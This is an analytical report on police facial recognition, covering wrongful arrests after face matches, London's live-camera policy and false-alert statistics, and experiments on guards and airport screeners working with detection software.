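Even a correct face match can lead police to an innocent person, because the face in the probe image may not be the offender's. In 2024, Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after a search correctly identified him in a bank's footage. He had gone there that day to cash a legitimate $1,500 cheque, and the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong clip. His lawyer said police had never checked the time of the transaction, which would have revealed the mistake.

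*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) investigates a similar error by Jacksonville police. A sex offender trying to meet a 13-year-old girl sent an undercover officer photographs he had copied from another man's Facebook page. A facial recognition search correctly identified the man in the photographs, a supermarket assistant manager with two children, but he had not sent them. Police arrested him, and a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them a baby, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. A better algorithm would not have led police to the real sender, but records from the dating app or the sender's internet connection might have.

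The Fargo case began with a picture on a fake identity card that a woman had used in a series of bank frauds. Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched for a match to the picture and found a social media photograph of Lipps. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports a statement by the police chief at the time, who said Fargo's detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo police had also searched with the banks' surveillance pictures. He pointed out that the face on a fake card might not belong to the person carrying it. Lipps's lawsuit claims that West Fargo police had the same lead and chose not to seek a warrant.

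Officers arrested Lipps in July 2025, and prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve. Part of her time in a Tennessee jail also involved an unrelated probation matter, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. The department has since stopped using information from West Fargo's system. In court, the city denies acting unlawfully and says its investigators did not rely on facial recognition alone. But it admits that it had no written policy or in-house training on the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. By early December 2026, it had asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

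In many of these cases, the match passed from one organisation to another. The Lipps match went from West Fargo to Fargo. The Kimberlee Williams match went from an unknown searcher to a bank, and then to three police departments, two of which never learned that it came from facial recognition. The Jacksonville sheriff's office ran the search that led police in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach to arrest Robert Dillon, who lived 300 miles away. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Dillon, names the sergeant responsible for such searches as a defendant. The officer who receives a match may get a name and a score without knowing which image the searcher used, how poor it was or how many other candidates the system returned. An investigator who cannot find this out should treat the match as an anonymous tip.

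### Telling the judge and the defence

Prosecutors and judges can question a weak match only if they know about it. One Montgomery County detective noticed that the bank had not explained how it identified Kimberlee Williams, and wrote that police would need "a separate verification". The detective who applied for charges wrote only that the bank's investigator had "developed Williams as the suspect". The ACLU (2026) quotes both statements in a letter to the county's police chief and argues that the omission misled the court.

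One of the three departments told the Post that it corroborates outside tips and that a court official reviews all charges for probable cause. But that official can judge only what the application contains. The phrase "identified by a bank investigator" sounds as if the investigator had examined transactions or recognised a customer. It would have prompted questions if the application had said that the suspect was suggested by an unknown person's face search.

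A federal judge in Kentucky made a similar point in November 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a Florence detective who had him arrested for cheque fraud, allegedly on a face match alone. The judge found "good reason" to think that no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion, and refused the detective immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial.

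The defence needs to know that a search took place, and it needs the probe image and any edits to it, the name of the algorithm, the size of the gallery, the full candidate list and the reviewer's notes. Robert Williams's lawyers learned only through his lawsuit that other searches with the same image had not returned him. If the defence had known this earlier, it could have challenged the match before he had to sue.

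Defendants with a right to this information may still not get it. An appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, accused of robbing a phone shop in New Jersey, was entitled to details of the search that had identified him. But New York police had run the search, and the state successfully argued that a New Jersey court could not compel them to hand over the records. Arteaga had an alibi, but two shop employees had picked him from line-ups. He pleaded guilty after nearly four years in jail awaiting trial.

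### How often police skip corroboration

The best evidence on ordinary practice in the United States comes from The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Its reporters identified 75 police departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of arrests it had led to. The records of 17 departments were too sparse to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the remaining 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

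The investigation shows that the failure was common among departments whose work outsiders could check. The 65% is the share of departments, 15 of 23, that made at least one arrest after a match without corroboration, not the share of arrests that lacked it. The 23 departments were those that kept detailed records and released them, not a random sample, and departments with poor records might well be worse. Not all the suspects were innocent. Florence, where Osorio was arrested, had four such cases, and one of those suspects pleaded guilty. The local prosecutor told the Post that he trusted officers to use common sense when identifying suspects.

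Counts of wrongful arrests are much smaller, and they differ. The Post knew of eight in January 2025. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU listed 14 in April 2026, and by June the organisation had found at least 15, including Richardson's. In September 2026, Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* quoted the latest figure, at least 16, from Clare Garvie, now at the Policing Project.

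The totals depend partly on what counts as a facial recognition error. The Post included Vernau, but the ACLU's April list leaves him out, presumably because the software identified him correctly. The list includes Jason Killinger, whom police in Reno arrested after a casino's live system mistook him for a banned customer. It does not include Osorio or the Jacksonville man with the stolen photographs. Adding Osorio, the Jacksonville man, Vernau and Richardson to the April list would give 18. Choudhury would not count in any of these totals, because he was arrested in England.

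All the counts are probably too low. A case becomes known only if the suspect is cleared and somebody discovers the search. Kimberlee Williams did not learn for years why police had suspected her, and at the time of the Post's investigation only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure. An innocent person who pleaded guilty would not appear in the totals. Known errors are few compared with the millions of searches police have run, as supporters of the technology point out, but this comparison cannot give an error rate because most searches don't lead to an arrest and nobody knows how many mistakes went unnoticed.

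### Detroit's rules

Detroit police wrongfully arrested Oliver, Robert Williams and Woodruff after face matches. The department's 2019 policy stated in capitals that a match was not a positive identification, but it required only further investigation, and a line-up seemed to satisfy that. In 2024 the city settled Robert Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed to stricter rules. Officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a line-up or other visual identification. Before holding a line-up, they must have reliable independent evidence that the suspect committed the crime. Indiana law has a similar requirement for line-ups.

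These rules specify which evidence does not count. Under these rules, Richardson's two witnesses would not have been enough for a warrant, and officers could not have shown the witnesses his photograph without other evidence.

Detroit police's facial recognition searches fell from 136 in 2021 to 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. The settlement probably explains part of the fall, but searches were already declining before it, and the lawsuits and publicity may have made detectives cautious.

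Detroit has had no known wrongful arrests since Woodruff's, but this is weak evidence that the rules work because police ran so few searches. The 236 searches in 2021 and 2023 led to one known wrongful arrest, hers. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would lead to about 0.16 wrongful arrests, so there would most likely have been none even without new rules. The figures also don't show how many crimes went unsolved because detectives searched less.

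### Better procedure or a ban

Some defenders of facial recognition blame these arrests on the police. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* argues that the software usually works and that officers fail to do their jobs. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, which runs the search system that Jacksonville uses, insists that results are "never 'matches'" and always require independent investigation. On this view, police could keep using the tool if they followed the procedure.

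The ACLU replies that police have had the procedure for years. Wessler argued in 2024 that warnings had become standard and had failed, whether because of trust in computers, poor training or pressure to close cases. He thought the best remedy was a ban, which more than 20 American jurisdictions have. Two cases in Jacksonville support his point about warnings. After Dillon's case, the sheriff said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered a face match as probable cause. His officers then pursued Richardson on the basis of a face match and two line-ups.

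Stricter rules may work even though warnings failed. Jacksonville's officers could believe that they had corroborated the match because nobody had told them that a line-up did not qualify. Detroit's rules make that clear. They would also still have allowed the technology's best-known successes. For example, federal agents used it to find a man suspected of child sexual abuse, a lead they would not have had under a ban. They then collected images from his devices, and he was convicted on that evidence.

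Strict rules also mean that police must let some guilty people go when a face match is their only evidence. The rules work only if somebody enforces them. Most of the departments that the Post criticised were breaking their own policies, and supervisors who want a case closed may accept weak evidence as independent.

A local ban can still leave police free to act on searches run by others. Fargo did not operate an identification system, and neither the bank nor Montgomery County's police is known to have run the search that named Kimberlee Williams. In its letter, the ACLU therefore asks the county to refuse all outside results and to adopt Detroit's rules for its own searches. The county's current policy already requires "additional, independently obtained evidence" but does not specify whether a line-up qualifies.

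## Responding to a live alert on the street

Officers have less to establish after a live alert than after a retrospective search. The police already know whom they want and why, often because a court has issued a warrant, so officers only have to establish whether the person walking past is the person on the list. Eurasia Review's opinion article *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* makes the same distinction. Officers can confirm someone's identity in minutes with a passport, but when a CCTV search produces a name, they also need evidence about the crime.

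### From the watchlist to the stop

The Metropolitan Police is Britain's largest user of the technology. Two High Court judges examined its rules in April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). Under those rules, an officer must apply in writing for each deployment, and an authorising officer must find it proportionate. The force may use the cameras at crime hotspots, at places where missing people are likely to be, to protect events or critical sites, or where intelligence suggests a particular person will turn up. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for that part of London.

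The reason for the deployment determines who goes on the watchlist. At a crime hotspot, the list can include people wanted by the courts, people suspected of serious crimes or of offences typical of the area, and people under certain court orders. Staff delete it within 24 hours. In 2026 the lists held between about 15,000 and 19,000 people, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026*. Most of the pictures are custody photographs. CCTV stills are not accurate enough to use, according to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, so police cannot use the cameras to look for someone they know only from a shop's footage.

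During the deployment, the system blurs the faces of passers-by who cause no alert and deletes their templates. The operator monitors the video and supports the specially trained "engagement officers". After an alert, these officers decide whether the match is "viable" and consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have caused a false alert. An alert must not lead automatically to a stop, but the policy sets a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person after this check.

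An alert alone does not justify an arrest, search or detention, so officers should make further enquiries first. If someone refuses to cooperate and an officer honestly believes that an arrest cannot wait, the officer may arrest the person and check afterwards. Western Australia's police also have a rule that an alert alone is not grounds for using police powers.

A correct alert can end in a short conversation as well as an arrest. The Straits Times describes two alerts during a deployment in Victoria, central London. Officers questioned the first man briefly and let him go, and police later said he was on the list because of court-imposed restrictions. Half an hour later, two officers stopped and handcuffed a second man, who waited beside the road for a police van.

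The force publishes one line of figures after each deployment. In Brixton on 14 May 2026, for example, the cameras ran for seven hours and 20 minutes and scanned about 39,700 faces. They produced 25 alerts, which the force recorded as correct, and these led to 15 arrests, two other outcomes and eight cases of "no action". With some exceptions, the force deletes the video within 31 days, so the footage of a stop may no longer exist if the person complains later.

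### What an officer can learn face to face

An officer on the street can gather more information than a reviewer at a screen, who has only two pictures. The officer can see the face from several angles, judge the person's height and look for scars or tattoos. The officer can also hear the person's voice, ask for a name and date of birth and check them against police records, look at documents, and scan fingerprints. The person can explain the resemblance, for instance by saying that the wanted man is a brother.

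These clues differ greatly in value. Anyone can give a false name, and a wanted person has a reason to. A photograph on an official document is harder to fake, though it may not be enough to tell close relatives apart. If the police record describes a large arm tattoo and the person doesn't have one, the alert is almost certainly wrong. Fingerprints are better still, because they don't depend on the face.

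The few figures available suggest that meeting the person prevents more wrongful arrests than comparing the pictures. Holgate and Farbey report 12 false alerts in London between January and 10 October 2025, and in four of these officers had no contact with the person. Western Australia had nine false alerts in a five-month trial in 2026. Its police commissioner, Col Blanch, said each led to a conversation and relevant questions, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). Neither force reports arresting anyone after a false alert. Comparing the pictures therefore prevented at most four stops out of 21 false alerts, and officers released all 17 people they approached.

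The comparison may have helped more than this suggests, because Western Australia might not have counted alerts that officers rejected on the screen, or less, because some of the four people in London could have disappeared into the crowd. The 17 may still have been harmed even though they avoided arrest, because police stopped and questioned them in public for resembling somebody else.

Blanch compared responding to an alert with responding to a member of the public who points out a suspect. The comparison is fair for the officer's next step, which in both cases should be to ask questions. But an officer can ask a member of the public how they know the suspect and how sure they are. The software supplies only two images and a score, and its reputation for accuracy may influence the officer more than either.

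Several pressures discourage officers from using what they can see and hear. They have little time, and they may have to put their own safety first if the watchlist entry concerns violence. An innocent person may become angry or refuse to answer, which can look like guilt. Officers also have more to lose from releasing a wanted rapist, which could end a career, than from holding the wrong man for another ten minutes, which does not appear in the published figures. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* points to a growing body of research suggesting that live alerts change whom officers find suspicious and so weaken human review.

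### The stop of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past the cameras near London Bridge station. Thompson, a Black Londoner in his thirties, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. The system matched him to his brother, and the alert led officers to Thompson. A court had issued a warrant for the brother for breaking bail after he was accused of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

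The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They ended the stop after looking at the police record on his brother, and a picture of his passport on his phone confirmed who he was.

Big Brother Watch, the campaign group whose director later sued alongside him, says in *Facial recognition fight* that the stop lasted over 20 minutes and that officers inspected him for scars and tattoos. South West Londoner reports a 30-minute stop, during which he showed several identity documents. The judgment gives no duration.

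The officers had doubts from the start, so simple trust in the machine does not explain what happened. They continued the stop despite their doubts, and Thompson had to prove that he was someone else. The face-to-face check eventually worked, since nobody arrested him. But before they threatened him, the officers could have consulted the police record that later helped to clear him.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, began legal action in May 2024. The force was already reviewing its policy and published a new one that September. It then settled the claim over the stop and agreed to pay Thompson a sum the judgment does not specify. The claimants still challenged the new policy, saying it gave officers too much freedom to choose where to put the cameras and whom to look for. The judges dismissed this challenge on 21 April 2026, finding the rules clear enough to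 prevent arbitrary decisions.

The court did not rule on whether the officers had treated Thompson properly. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) stresses that the judges were not assessing the merits of the technology, and the claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, therefore thinks the narrow challenge left significant questions open. Sir Mark Rowley, the force's commissioner, welcomed the judgment as significant, according to Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* (2026). Big Brother Watch is raising money for an appeal.

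The force has also raised its threshold since the stop, from 0.6 to 0.62 and then to 0.64 in July 2024. That might not have helped Thompson, because the judges describe him and his brother as highly similar, and a higher threshold is least likely to prevent a false match when the person scanned is a close relative of someone on the watchlist.

### Counting wrong alerts

Police forces usually divide their false alerts by the number of faces scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts gives a very different impression.

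| Deployments | Faces | Alerts | False | False, share of faces | False, share of alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% | 962 |
| Metropolitan Police, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | about 4.6 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% | 1,496 |
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% | 79 |
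| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.0007% | 3.1% | 122 |
| Essex Police, October 2023 to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% | 11 |

The London figures for 2026 are totals across the 295 deployments in the force's record. Western Australia's early figures are in Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*, and the Essex figures are in Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025).

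In London in 2026, a shopper's chance of being wrongly picked out by the cameras on one walk down the street was about one in 270,000. Once there was an alert, the chance that the officer had the wrong person in front of them was about one in 170 in London and one in 32 in Western Australia. The share of alerts that are wrong is more useful for judging human review than the share of faces wrongly flagged, because review begins only when there is an alert.

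Both figures depend on more than the software. Essex and London had nearly the same error rate per face in 2024–25, but the share of alerts that were wrong was about three times as high in Essex. Fewer listed people walked past the cameras there, so there were fewer correct alerts for each false one. The ratio is uncertain because Essex had only one false alert, but any force can reduce its share of wrong alerts by putting cameras where more wanted people pass, even if the algorithm doesn't improve.

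The rate per face has the opposite weakness, because scanning more uninvolved people makes it look better. At the Perth Royal Show, Western Australia's cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts. According to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026), railway police in London scanned over 500,000 faces in a £320,000 trial, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The trial's error rate per face was still lower than the Metropolitan Police's.

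The false alert rate also depends on the length of the watchlist. Western Australia's list held about 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*, while London's held about 18,000. If those sizes were typical, London had roughly one false alert in five billion comparisons, and Western Australia one in 600 million. London therefore outperformed Western Australia by much more per comparison than per face, possibly because it used a stricter threshold.

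Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objects to Western Australia's error rate and wants it based on how many arrests end in conviction. If half of the 122 people avoided conviction, he argues, the error rate would be 50%. This confuses whether the cameras identified someone correctly with whether a court convicted them. A court may acquit someone whom the cameras identified correctly, and a conviction for an unrelated offence would not show that the alert was right. Convictions are still worth publishing because they help show whether the right people were on the watchlist.

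### From the London trials to current systems

When London police first tested the cameras, most alerts were wrong. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the trials for a 2019 report. They could analyse 42 alerts, of which operators judged 26 credible. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, and 14 were the wrong person. Only eight of the 42 alerts (19%) proved correct. *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), an article by the face-comparison company CaraComp, still cites the 14 mistaken stops as a warning.

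Fussey and Murray found that officers tended to assume they should intervene. Some approached people before the operators had finished comparing the images, so the review came too late to prevent the stop. When operators compared the images, they often accepted the system's match. Even if all 16 alerts they rejected were wrong, they caught only 16 of at least 30 errors.

The systems have improved greatly since then. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) summarises an analysis of every deployment in England and Wales by Leapwise, a policing consultancy. False alerts outnumbered correct ones each year from 2017 to 2020, but in 2025, up to late September, there were 1,898 correct alerts and 13 false ones. At the Notting Hill Carnival, 95 of 96 alerts were false in 2017, compared with two of 98 in 2025. On the Carnival weekend in 2026, the Metropolitan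 Police recorded 221 alerts around Notting Hill, one of them false.

Better software and stricter thresholds have both reduced false alerts. The Metropolitan Police has used a newer algorithm from the Japanese company NEC since 2020. In a National Physical Laboratory test of the force's system at a threshold of 0.6, about one face in 6,000 caused a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000. In operational use from January to 10 September 2024, mostly at the same threshold, the rate was one in 33,435. In 2026, at 0.64 and with longer watchlists, it was about one in 270,000. The rise of 0.04 clearly matters, but it cannot account for the whole difference because the test and the deployments involved different crowds.

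Ordinary deployments cannot show how many more listed people now walk past unnoticed, because nobody knows which wanted people were in the crowd.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

On average, an officer working in London in 2026 would have seen one false alert in about 17 deployments. Many officers will have dealt with a hundred correct alerts without seeing a false one. In laboratory experiments, people missed more mismatched faces when mismatches were rare, and officers on the street could do the same.

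Some of this reluctance to doubt an alert is reasonable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that officers think the person looks different from the watchlist picture in 5% of correct alerts, because photographs go out of date, and in 60% of wrong ones. That impression multiplies the odds that the alert is wrong by 12, but if wrong alerts are rare enough, the alert is still probably right.

| Setting | Wrong before the officer looks | Wrong after the officer sees a difference |
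|---|---|---|
| People stopped in the trials Fussey and Murray observed | 64% | 95% |
| London alerts, January to 10 September 2024 | 2.1% | 20% |
| London alerts, January to October 2026 | 0.6% | 7% |

In the early trials, an officer's doubt that the person stopped matched the alert should have been almost enough to end the stop. Now the alert is probably correct even when the officer has the same doubt. It is therefore reasonable for officers to keep checking, but if they assume the alert is right despite their doubt, they will hold the rare innocent person for longer.

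An accurate system therefore makes strong, quick checks more valuable. A recorded tattoo or a reliable identity document can outweigh odds of 170 to 1, but a vague sense that the face looks wrong cannot. Along with the two pictures, the alert could give officers the wanted person's height, marks and known close relatives, so they can check more than the resemblance. Fingerprints would settle most cases, but demanding them from everyone would turn a brief mistake into the kind of stop that Thompson experienced.

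Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that most research shows people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, and that requiring them to do so gives a false sense of security. This is a serious objection to on-screen review, where the reviewer compares the same faces as the software. It applies less to an officer who gets new evidence from the person. The release of all 17 people in London and Western Australia supports that distinction, though the figures come from the forces themselves.

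### What the published figures leave out

In its record for 2026, the Metropolitan Police counts about 50 "unconfirmed" alerts as correct, presumably meaning that staff believed the match but nobody verified the person's identity. If all of these were wrong, the share of false alerts would be 2.3% instead of 0.6%. Most are probably right, given how accurate the other alerts were.

The column for unconfirmed false alerts contains only zeros. An alert that officers rejected on the screen and never followed up would seem to belong there. Either officers verified every alert they doubted, or the force classifies rejected alerts differently. The public therefore cannot calculate how many errors the comparison catches before anyone approaches the person. Some entries also contain slips. The entry for King's Cross on 16 May lists three alerts and three arrests but no correct alerts.

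The record also omits how many people officers wrongly stopped and how long they held them, though the force has released such details separately. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025, and spoke to the others for under five minutes. That is far shorter than the reported length of Thompson's stop, but the 2026 record doesn't show whether the improvement has lasted. Publishing more is feasible, since *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a Home Office table covering cameras at the port of Holyhead, has a separate column for "incorrect interventions".

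Eight of those ten people were Black. The National Physical Laboratory's test found no statistically significant difference by race, and ten errors are too few to measure any difference precisely. But even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance only about once in 80 times. The cause might be the algorithm or the make-up of the watchlist, since a false alert requires someone on the list who looks like the person scanned. The deployment record gives no ethnic breakdown of the people scanned, the people on the watchlists or the people falsely flagged, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

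The force's spending is hard to assess as well. Garbett (2026), a London Assembly member who wants the force to stop using the cameras, argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that without the full cost of deployments, the force cannot prove that they do more for public safety than other policing would. Arrest totals are not enough to show this, because officers might have found some of the same people by visiting their homes.

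## The case for pairing security guards with AI, and the experiments that test it

A police officer who responds to a live alert can learn things from the person that cameras don't show. The argument for augmented security is that the same is true of guards, who are already on site when software detects a problem.

In *From human to hybrid* (Stauch, 2023), a product director at Verkada, which sells AI-based security systems, imagines a guard patrolling a large zoo at night. The guard follows events on a phone while a remote team watches the cameras and sensors in the rest of the zoo. The team can warn off an intruder through loudspeakers or call the police. People still do most of the watching in this example. *From Guards to Guardians*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management, gives AI more of that work. Rachelle Loyear, a vice president at the security company Allied Universal,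 and security consultant Jeffrey Slotnick wrote it. They expect software to monitor, patrol and raise alerts, and people to decide what the alerts mean. Neither article reports a test of the idea.

### What the argument claims

The case for pairing guards with AI rests on several claims, which need different evidence. The best supported is that people cannot watch many cameras well. *Looking for trouble*, a study of how CCTV operators search their screens, summarises an older experiment with footage from prison cameras. Participants noticed 83% of suspicious events when they watched four monitors, 84% with nine and 64% with sixteen. At a site with sixteen cameras, watching all of them is still better than watching nine, which would catch only about 47% of the site's events. Attention also fades with time, which is why European rules give airport screeners a break of at least 10 minutes after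 about 20 minutes of looking at X-ray images. Software can process every feed all night, but that doesn't show that it recognises the right things.

Advocates also claim that people understand situations better than software does. In Loyear and Slotnick's example, software reports someone loitering by a side door at 3:42 a.m. An analyst watches the video, checks the door records and concludes that the person is probably sheltering from the rain. A guard on site could ask them. Guards can also help someone who is hurt or keep visitors away from danger, which software cannot do. But Stauch points out that many guards are unarmed and cannot make arrests, so they can only try to deter an intruder or call the police.

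The hardest claim to establish is that people and software catch each other's mistakes. Guards who only check alerts can dismiss false alarms, but they can't correct the software's misses, because a missed incident produces no alert. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software notices 80% of incidents, and that guards confirm 90% of its correct alerts and dismiss 95% of its false ones. Together they act on 72% of incidents, fewer than the software noticed, but with far fewer false alarms. To catch more incidents than the software does, guards must also find some themselves. If they independently noticed 30% of all incidents on patrol, the total would rise to about 80%, which only makes up for the correct alerts they dismissed.

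Checking alerts and patrolling serve different purposes, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the other. Combining a person's face judgments with an algorithm's avoids the problem because both rate every pair of faces.

### The Louvre theft

On 19 October 2025, thieves used a lift to reach a first-floor window of the Louvre in Paris and stole jewels valued at €88 million. Some security leaders later said that AI could have stopped the thieves. Security Management's *Risk vs. Reward* notes that many of these leaders sell AI security products, but agrees that their claim has some merit.

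An outdoor camera recorded the Louvre thieves' preparations while nobody was watching. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records the sworn testimony that officials who investigated the theft for the culture ministry gave to a parliamentary committee. The footage clearly showed the lift going up and the thieves arriving at the parapet. The control room had too few screens to display every camera, and its staff did not bring up this one until 9:38, four minutes after the window alarm went off. Good Morning America puts the delay at about four minutes, while Smithsonian Magazine and Security Management give up to eight. The testimony fits the shorter figure if the count starts at the break-in.

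Noël Corbin, who led the inspectors, said that guards or police could have prevented the escape if they had been 30 seconds faster. Software that spotted the lift and showed it on a screen might have saved those 30 seconds. However, the camera was an old, poor-quality analogue model, and a lift against a building in daylight could easily pass for maintenance work. Nobody has shown that a detection system would have flagged it without also flagging many harmless vehicles.

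The museum lost more time after the alarms had worked. The window sensor reacted within two seconds. A member of staff radioed that there was a violent intrusion in the Apollo Gallery, and the control room brought up the camera inside, which showed two men with power cutters. A lowered blind hid the window they had used. When the control room called the police at 9:35:33, staff there could not say where the thieves had got in. The police headed for the main entrance. Guards from Securitas, a private company, waited outside for more than two minutes before they learned that the thieves had come from the riverside.

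Linking the window alarm, the nearest camera and the guards' radios could have dealt with that delay without AI. The investigators also thought that stronger window glass would have gained valuable seconds.

Faster information would have reached poorly prepared staff. In 2024, only 3% of the staff in the department responsible for visitors and surveillance had training on theft and intrusion. French museums had spent ten years preparing mainly for terrorist attacks. The staff in the gallery got the visitors to safety, as their instructions required, but several panicked or froze. But when the Securitas guards and the museum's own response team reached the quay outside, they kept the thieves from destroying evidence, including DNA that later helped identify them.

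### People watching a crowd with and without AI

In *Hybrid Security Systems*, Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024) tested training and AI together. They recruited 30 students and local residents in Iowa and randomly assigned each to a trained or an untrained group, apparently 15 in each. Four days after the training session, all the participants watched a 20-minute video of a crowd. They used the cursor to point out abnormal behaviour, such as running, sitting, sleeping or moving against the crowd, and explained aloud what they had seen. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an algorithm marking what it had detected.

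| Change when AI was added | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents missed, per person | 14.53 fewer | 18.33 fewer |
| Mistakes, per person | 8.60 more | about 1.6 more, not significant |
| Response time | 1.81 seconds faster | 1.12 seconds faster |

The figures for misses and mistakes are counts, not percentages. The paper refers to a "number of misses", and each published average is a whole number divided by 15, as expected for counts from 15 people. The trained group's increase of 1.6 can be calculated from the other averages. A mistake presumably meant reporting something normal as abnormal.

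Ameen and colleagues don't give the total number of incidents, so readers can't calculate a hit rate from these counts. With AI, untrained participants found an average of 14.53 more incidents than before, and trained participants found 29.34 more than that, so the video must have contained at least 44, or more than two a minute. A guard may go a whole night without an incident. The experiment did not test such long uneventful stretches, where software should help most because it doesn't get tired.

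Training made a larger difference than the software. Trained participants without AI found 11 more incidents per person than untrained participants with AI, and made 21 fewer mistakes. Part of this advantage may come from learning which behaviours the researchers counted. The list included sitting down and wheelchairs, which an untrained person has no particular reason to report. Among untrained participants, AI raised confidence by 22 points on a 100-point scale even as their mistakes increased. The paper's discussion says that AI did not significantly affect trust or confidence in either group, which contradicts the paper's results for the untrained group.

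The benefit of AI is less certain than that of training, because every participant worked first without the AI and then with it. They seem to have watched the same video both times, so some of the improvement could be due to practice or memory. The researchers could have avoided this problem by giving half of each group the AI first. Practice does not as easily explain the extra mistakes untrained participants made with the AI. They may have accepted the algorithm's false detections or become more willing to report things.

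The experiment also had no condition in which the algorithm worked alone. If it marked nearly every incident correctly, the participants may have made its results worse. None of them was a working guard, and none had to walk over to an incident and decide what to do. The results are a reason to train people before giving them AI, but they cannot show that a person with AI does better than AI alone.

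Other evidence on CCTV is thin. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness*, an experiment on operators' sustained attention, describes research on how well people monitor CCTV as scarce. In 2013, Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore examined how the accuracy and displayed confidence of a semi-automated CCTV system affected operators' vigilance, reliance and workload. These measures matter for designing such a system, but they don't establish how many more incidents operators would catch with it.

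### Airport screeners and explosives detectors

Studies of baggage screening provide better evidence, because the participants are often professionals and the researchers know exactly how good the machine is. At some airports, an explosives detector draws a red frame around a suspicious area of the X-ray image, and a screener decides whether to send the bag for a search. Loyear and Slotnick propose the same division of work for guards.

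*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports a test of 122 airport screeners on simulated baggage. CASRA, the Swiss research centre that ran the experiment, gives the results for three simulated detectors in its newsletter, *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021).

| Detector | Explosives it flagged | Harmless bags it flagged | Share of its alarms that were right | Share of its alarms screeners followed |
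|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Set to give fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners followed alarms about as often as the alarms were right, and they followed correct alarms more often than false ones. But with the typical detector, they dismissed about half of its correct alarms for bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator of a complete bomb and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. Screeners with a detector therefore found fewer bare explosives than the detector had flagged, but more than screeners without one. People who check faces with an algorithm's help show the same pattern.

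Complete bombs were different because screeners can recognise the parts. With a detector, screeners found between 79% and 88% of these bombs, far more than the two weaker detectors flagged and about as many as the best one did. They also dismissed most of the typical detector's false alarms, so they sent on about as many harmless bags as colleagues whose detectors gave a quarter as many false alarms.

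Psychologists call the habit of ignoring alarms after many false ones the cry-wolf effect. It could be worse in real work, because threats are rarer there. If a detector flags a share *h* of threats and a share *f* of harmless bags, and a share *p* of all bags contain a threat, then

share of alarms that are right = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

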